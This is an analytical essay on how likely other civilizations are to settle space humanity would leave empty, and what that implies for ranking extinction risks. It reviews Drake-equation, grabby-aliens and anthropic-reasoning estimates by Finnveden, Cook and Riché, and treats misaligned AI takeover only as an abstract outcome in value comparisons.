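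Whether this works for AI depends on whether the disaster would leave space open to aliens. Take a technology with a 60% chance of making human settlement worth 1.5 instead of 1, and a 40% chance of ending humanity. If space would otherwise stay empty, the gamble is worth 0.9, and humanity should refuse it. Now suppose that equally good aliens would settle 70% of the space if humanity died out. If the disaster is an engineered pandemic, it leaves a future worth 0.7, so the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.28, or 1.18. Leaving aside the deaths of everyone alive, humanity should accept. But if the disaster is an AI that spreads through space and creates nothing of value, the aliens never get their 70%, and the gamble is still worth only 0.9.

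In the comments, Ryan Carey objected that AI could kill aliens, and Colbourn called misaligned AI an existential risk to everything it could ever reach, including aliens. If AI could also seize space that aliens would have held whether or not humans survived, the gamble on AI would be worse with aliens than without them. Tabarrok's conclusion holds for biotechnology, but it holds for AI only if a failed AI would probably not spread into space.

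### Reasons to leave aliens room

All of this assumes that people care about what aliens would do with the space, but some philosophical views give aliens a claim to it on other grounds. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher in the symposium, does not think that creating happy people makes the world better, but does want things to go well for whoever will exist. MacAskill replied that nearly anything we do changes which humans will exist later, so we can hardly benefit particular future humans. Our actions do not change who the distant aliens will be, so leaving them resources could make particular individuals better off. On St Jules's view, though, this would count only for aliens who would exist anyway, not for further generations born because there was more room.

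Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) offers a reason for this view even to people who see no value in what aliens want. It relies on the possibility that human and alien decisions are correlated. If they are, our respecting other value systems is evidence that distant agents who reason as we do will respect ours, even though we can't physically affect them. A commenter applied this to the forum question, arguing that if we focus on preventing the catastrophes that would take resources from others, agents elsewhere are more likely to do the same, and some of the civilizations they spare will share our values.

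*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, concludes that it may be important to make advanced AI cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it is aligned. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively estimates that cooperating with distant evolved aliens should make people care 1.5 to 10 times as much about such interventions.

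In the comparison of extinction with takeover, cooperation acts like an increase in a. If it raised a from v/2 to v, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 3.3 with q at 0.7. But human settlement also takes space from aliens, so the same change would cut the value of human survival from 0.65v to 0.3v. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* points out that ECL might also give people a reason to care about a misaligned AI's values. That would raise m and make takeover look less bad.

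The argument depends on how strongly our decisions correlate with those of agents who have different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents' decisions correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. If so, our restraint is mostly evidence about agents who would have served our values anyway, and gains us little from agents with different values.

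*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) reaches a similar recommendation without relying only on this kind of correlation. It suggests that powerful agents elsewhere may already have norms, that humanity may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that follows them, and that insisting on human norms at all costs might be arrogant as well as unwise. Bostrom allows that these agents might work at cross-purposes. But as *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) points out, he assumes for working purposes that their preferences overlap enough to treat as one. If they don't, an AI that tried to be a good neighbour would have to choose whose norms to follow, and leaving space open to one civilization could mean leaving it to another's enemy.

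## Whether other civilizations would fill the space

How much either view should change priorities depends on q, the fraction of humanity's space that others would settle if humanity did not. Estimates run from close to zero to 0.84. Different assumptions about astronomy explain only part of this range. The rest comes from disagreement about what people can infer from their own existence and whether they should count the choices of distant beings who reason exactly as they do.

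### The case that we are alone

The Fermi paradox is that the universe looks lifeless, although it has so many stars that intelligent life seems bound to have appeared many times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from false precision. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins and the time a civilization stays detectable. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

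In a toy example, the chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor takes a random value from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

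The real uncertainty is far wider. Sandberg and colleagues think that estimates of how readily life begins could be wrong by 200 orders of magnitude. When they put such ranges into the Drake equation, the average number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy is 27 million, yet there is a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. That chance rises to between 39% and 85% once they account for the failure to find any aliens. The 85% figure applies if the absence of settlers in our part of the galaxy also counts as evidence.

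In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill makes the related argument that intelligence may have needed such improbable steps that it is extremely rare, so we should not count on anyone to take our place. A year later, though, in the exchange with Ord, he thought a 90% chance of replacement was reasonable. Even if we are alone today, q is not quite zero, because others could still appear. But if nobody else has appeared in the observable universe in 13.8 billion years, newcomers are unlikely in the reachable part, which is less than 5% of its volume.

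### Why humanity's early arrival might point to aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use the date when humans appeared to infer that aliens are common. They assume that evolution had to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this model in 1983. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), his candidates for the hard steps included the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

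If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

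They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. On planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle value.

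Grabby civilizations would explain why we are early. If they will soon fill the universe, anyone who sees an empty sky must appear before then. Hanson and colleagues estimate two more numbers for their model. They get the birth rate of grabby civilizations by assuming that our own date is a typical time for one to start, and the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, but those travelling at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming.

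On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Other civilizations would take nearly all the space that humanity left empty, so q would be close to 1.

Biologists and earth scientists have questioned the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of humans or something like them was more predictable than the model implies, and that conditions on Earth could have delayed it. Unless planets around the longest-lived stars are habitable, humanity looks much less early without hard steps, and there is less need to invoke aliens to explain its timing. But intelligent life would also evolve more easily, so this criticism weakens Hanson's argument without giving much reason to think q is low.

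*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If machines can spread without changing how galaxies look, an apparently empty sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility and say that expansion could then be slower. Invisible expansion makes less difference to q, because settlers whom astronomers cannot see would still take the space.

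### What our existence is evidence for

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) objects that Sandberg and colleagues leave out the fact that one civilization exists. It argues that our existence should count against any theory that makes a civilization in the observable universe very unlikely. The main approaches to anthropic reasoning disagree about this, and a small example shows how.

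Suppose the universe is very large and is equally likely to contain 10 civilizations exactly like ours (the Rare hypothesis) or 1,000 (the Common hypothesis).

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class. If that class contains only observers in civilizations like ours, we would certainly find ourselves in such a civilization under either hypothesis, so each stays at 50%. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the random pick is from all possible observers. There are a hundred times as many observers like us under Common, so its probability rises to 99%.

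Anthropic decision theory (ADT), devised by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, leaves the probabilities at 50% but changes how we should act. Our exact copies will choose whatever we choose, so we are in effect choosing for all of them. Suppose policy A gains each civilization 3 units of value only if Rare is true, and policy B gains each civilization 1 unit only if Common is true. The expected value of A is 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15, and that of B is 0.5 × 1,000 × 1 = 500. Someone who wants to maximize total value should choose B, as they would under SIA.

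Causal decision theory counts only what our own choice brings about. If we keep the 50% probabilities, A is then worth 1.5 and B only 0.5, so we should choose A. The real choice between preventing extinction (A) and improving the quality of settlement (B) is roughly similar.

SSA can also lower the probability that aliens are common. Suppose Common adds 9,000 civilizations around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that burn longest. Then only a tenth of civilizations are like ours under Common, compared with all of them under Rare. If the reference class includes every civilization, SSA gives Rare a probability of 91%. SIA still gives Common 99%, because the number of civilizations like ours hasn't changed.

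### Finnveden's estimate

Finnveden applied SIA and ADT to the fact that no aliens have settled our galaxy. Finnveden assumed that civilizations usually take about 4.5 billion years to appear and that their probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. On those assumptions, about N = 1.74 × 10^16 planets could have sent settlers here by now. If a fraction f of Earth-like planets eventually produce a civilization able and willing to spread between galaxies, the probability that none of those N planets sent settlers here is (1 − f)^N.

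The number of copies of us is proportional to f, provided that a fixed share of civilizations go on to spread. Each possible rate therefore gets a weight of

f(1 − f)^N.

There are few copies of us if f is very low, and somebody would almost certainly have got here first if it is very high. The expected number of copies of us that nobody reached first therefore peaks in between, at f = 1/(N + 1), or about 5.7 × 10^−17. Finnveden's prior beliefs about f hardly shift this peak, because they are nearly flat across the relevant range.

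At this peak, the chance that nobody has yet reached a given galaxy is about 1/e, or 37%, so aliens would already hold about 63% of galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reaches the same 63% from a model without hard steps, in which settlers appear at a constant rate per galaxy and spread at a constant speed. Even if probes moved at only a tenth of the speed of light, settlers from one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now. The case for a crowded universe therefore doesn't depend on hard steps, but it still depends on SIA or a similar assumption, since Kipping finds that SSA gives little reason to prefer one level of crowding to another.

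To find out who would get the remaining space, Finnveden simulated a region 40 billion light-years in radius, from the Big Bang until planet formation had almost stopped. At the median value of f, Earth's probes reach 0.5% of their reachable universe before anyone else, and without Earth's probes, others would eventually take almost all of that share. Lower values of f are less likely but leave Earth much more space, and more of it would otherwise stay empty. Averaged over all values, Earth gets about 5% of its reachable universe, and others would have taken 64% of that share. Finnveden rounds this to "around 70%" in the summary.

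The average combines two very different kinds of future. In the more likely kind, humanity has many neighbours and its absence would hardly matter. The less likely kind, in which humanity has few neighbours and controls a great deal of space, lowers q to 0.64 because far more is at stake in it.

The figure falls to 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop quickly on them, and rises to 81% if both happen late. The anthropic weighting favours late formation over the main case by a factor of about 7.5, which is some reason to expect q to be above 0.64. In a comment, Finnveden gave a wider range of 30% to 95%, citing the doubt about travel between galaxies and the possibility that life became common more suddenly than the simulations allow.

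SIA also implies that civilizations rarely spread through space, because they can then be extremely common without any having reached us. Finnveden sets aside the extreme case, in which almost no civilization ever spreads, because our actions now would then have little effect on the distant future. That is reasonable when choosing between longtermist priorities, but it means the 0.64 figure applies only to futures where large-scale settlement is feasible.

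### Why later estimates disagree

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compares these approaches in a single model that includes hard steps, the habitability of different stars and the chance that a civilization becomes grabby. Cook tries three sets of starting beliefs about how easily intelligent life arises. The figures in the SSA and SIA rows below are probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe, while those for ADT are how much weight that possibility should get in our decisions.

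| Approach | Life fairly easy | Middle case | Life hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, maximizing total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, maximizing average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Someone who cares about average welfare gives less weight to a crowded universe, because humanity's descendants would make up a smaller share of everyone in it. The SSA row uses a reference class of all civilizations that have not become grabby. Cook says Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same class, yet they conclude that grabby civilizations are common, while Cook finds about an 85% chance that none are within our future reach.

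Cook suspects that Hanson and colleagues changed reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps by asking when life should appear on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. They then call humanity early by comparing it with civilizations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. If we use the wider class throughout, our early date is evidence against there being both many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets. One of these assumptions is probably false, in which case we are not especially early.

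The answer therefore depends heavily on red dwarfs under SSA, but hardly at all under SIA. If their planets can certainly support advanced life, we really are early, and a deadline set by aliens becomes a good explanation. When Cook uses broad priors and assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if we know only that we don't live inside alien territory, since aliens might be visible without our having noticed them. But *Solar Hegemony* (2025) concludes that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us, and that a simple deadline cannot explain why we orbit a star like the Sun. If that is right, people who accept SSA should expect q to be low.

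Riché estimates from Cook's results for ADT with total welfare that others would reach about 84% of the space a civilization from Earth would get. One of Cook's graphs shows how much of that space nobody else would reach, and Riché measured the areas on the graph and found an average of about 16%. Some stars would burn out before the others arrived, and Riché guesses that this could lower the 84% to 79%.

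Without the copies, q falls sharply, because our descendants get the most space in futures where they have no rivals, and nothing now offsets that by giving extra weight to crowded universes. Riché puts q at no more than 50% with Cook's starting beliefs and no more than 1% with Finnveden's. The 1% deserves little weight, because Finnveden chose a pessimistic starting guess, that life typically begins on one planet in 10^100, to show that anthropic reasoning could overcome it.

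The figures are low only for people who reject SIA and also follow causal decision theory, so that they don't see themselves as choosing for their copies. Someone who accepts SIA already believes that aliens are common, and gets 84% whether or not they count their copies' choices.

Riché argues that even people who are unsure about this should mostly act as if they were choosing for their copies. A large enough universe contains a vast number of copies, so the stakes are much higher if the copies' choices count. Riché admits that the argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that we can add up stakes across rival decision theories, and a theory could then prevail just because it implies larger effects.

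### Another species on Earth

All of these estimates leave out the possibility that another intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans. Ord told Big Think that the chance of something like humans evolving again is "much smaller" than people imagine, and that Earth probably has only about 500 million years left for complex life. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is more hopeful, because crows, dolphins and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately. But none of them has built up technology over generations, the step that Mogensen thought might be rare.

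If another species from Earth would settle space with probability r, and aliens would otherwise take a fraction q of it, the expected fraction taken is r + (1 − r)q. If q is 0.64, Tomasik's estimate of 10% for r raises the total only to about 0.68, while an r of 50% would raise it to 0.82. Someone convinced that there are no aliens would set q to 0, which makes the total r.

This assumes that a late start loses no reachable space, which is nearly true. Cook calculates that a delay of a century loses about 0.0000019% of the volume that ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach. At that rate, a delay of 500 million years would lose about a tenth of that volume.

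### Which pessimists should want humanity to survive

The pessimist's threshold of 1/q varies a good deal between the estimates:

| Estimate | q | How many times as bad as humans aliens must be | Value of survival to an optimist if aliens are as good as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, SSA, middle case | at most 0.15 | at least 6.7 | at least 85% of the naive value |
| Finnveden, lowest variation | 0.49 | 2.04 | 51% |
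| Finnveden, main case | 0.64 | 1.56 | 36% |
| Finnveden, highest variation | 0.81 | 1.23 | 19% |
| Riché, from Cook's results | 0.84 | 1.19 | 16% |

Finnveden's main-case figure is below Tomasik's threshold of 0.75, so on that figure a pessimist should prefer that humans never settle space. Riché's figure is above the threshold, so on his estimate human settlement is the lesser harm. Both figures are below 0.875, Tomasik's threshold for a more harmful rogue AI.

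Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mild pessimist needs a q of only 0.4 to favor human survival, so they should favor it on any of these estimates except the one from SSA. Their stronger pessimist needs 0.77, so they should favor survival only if Riché's figure or Finnveden's highest variation is right and aliens would create as much value and disvalue in total as humans would.
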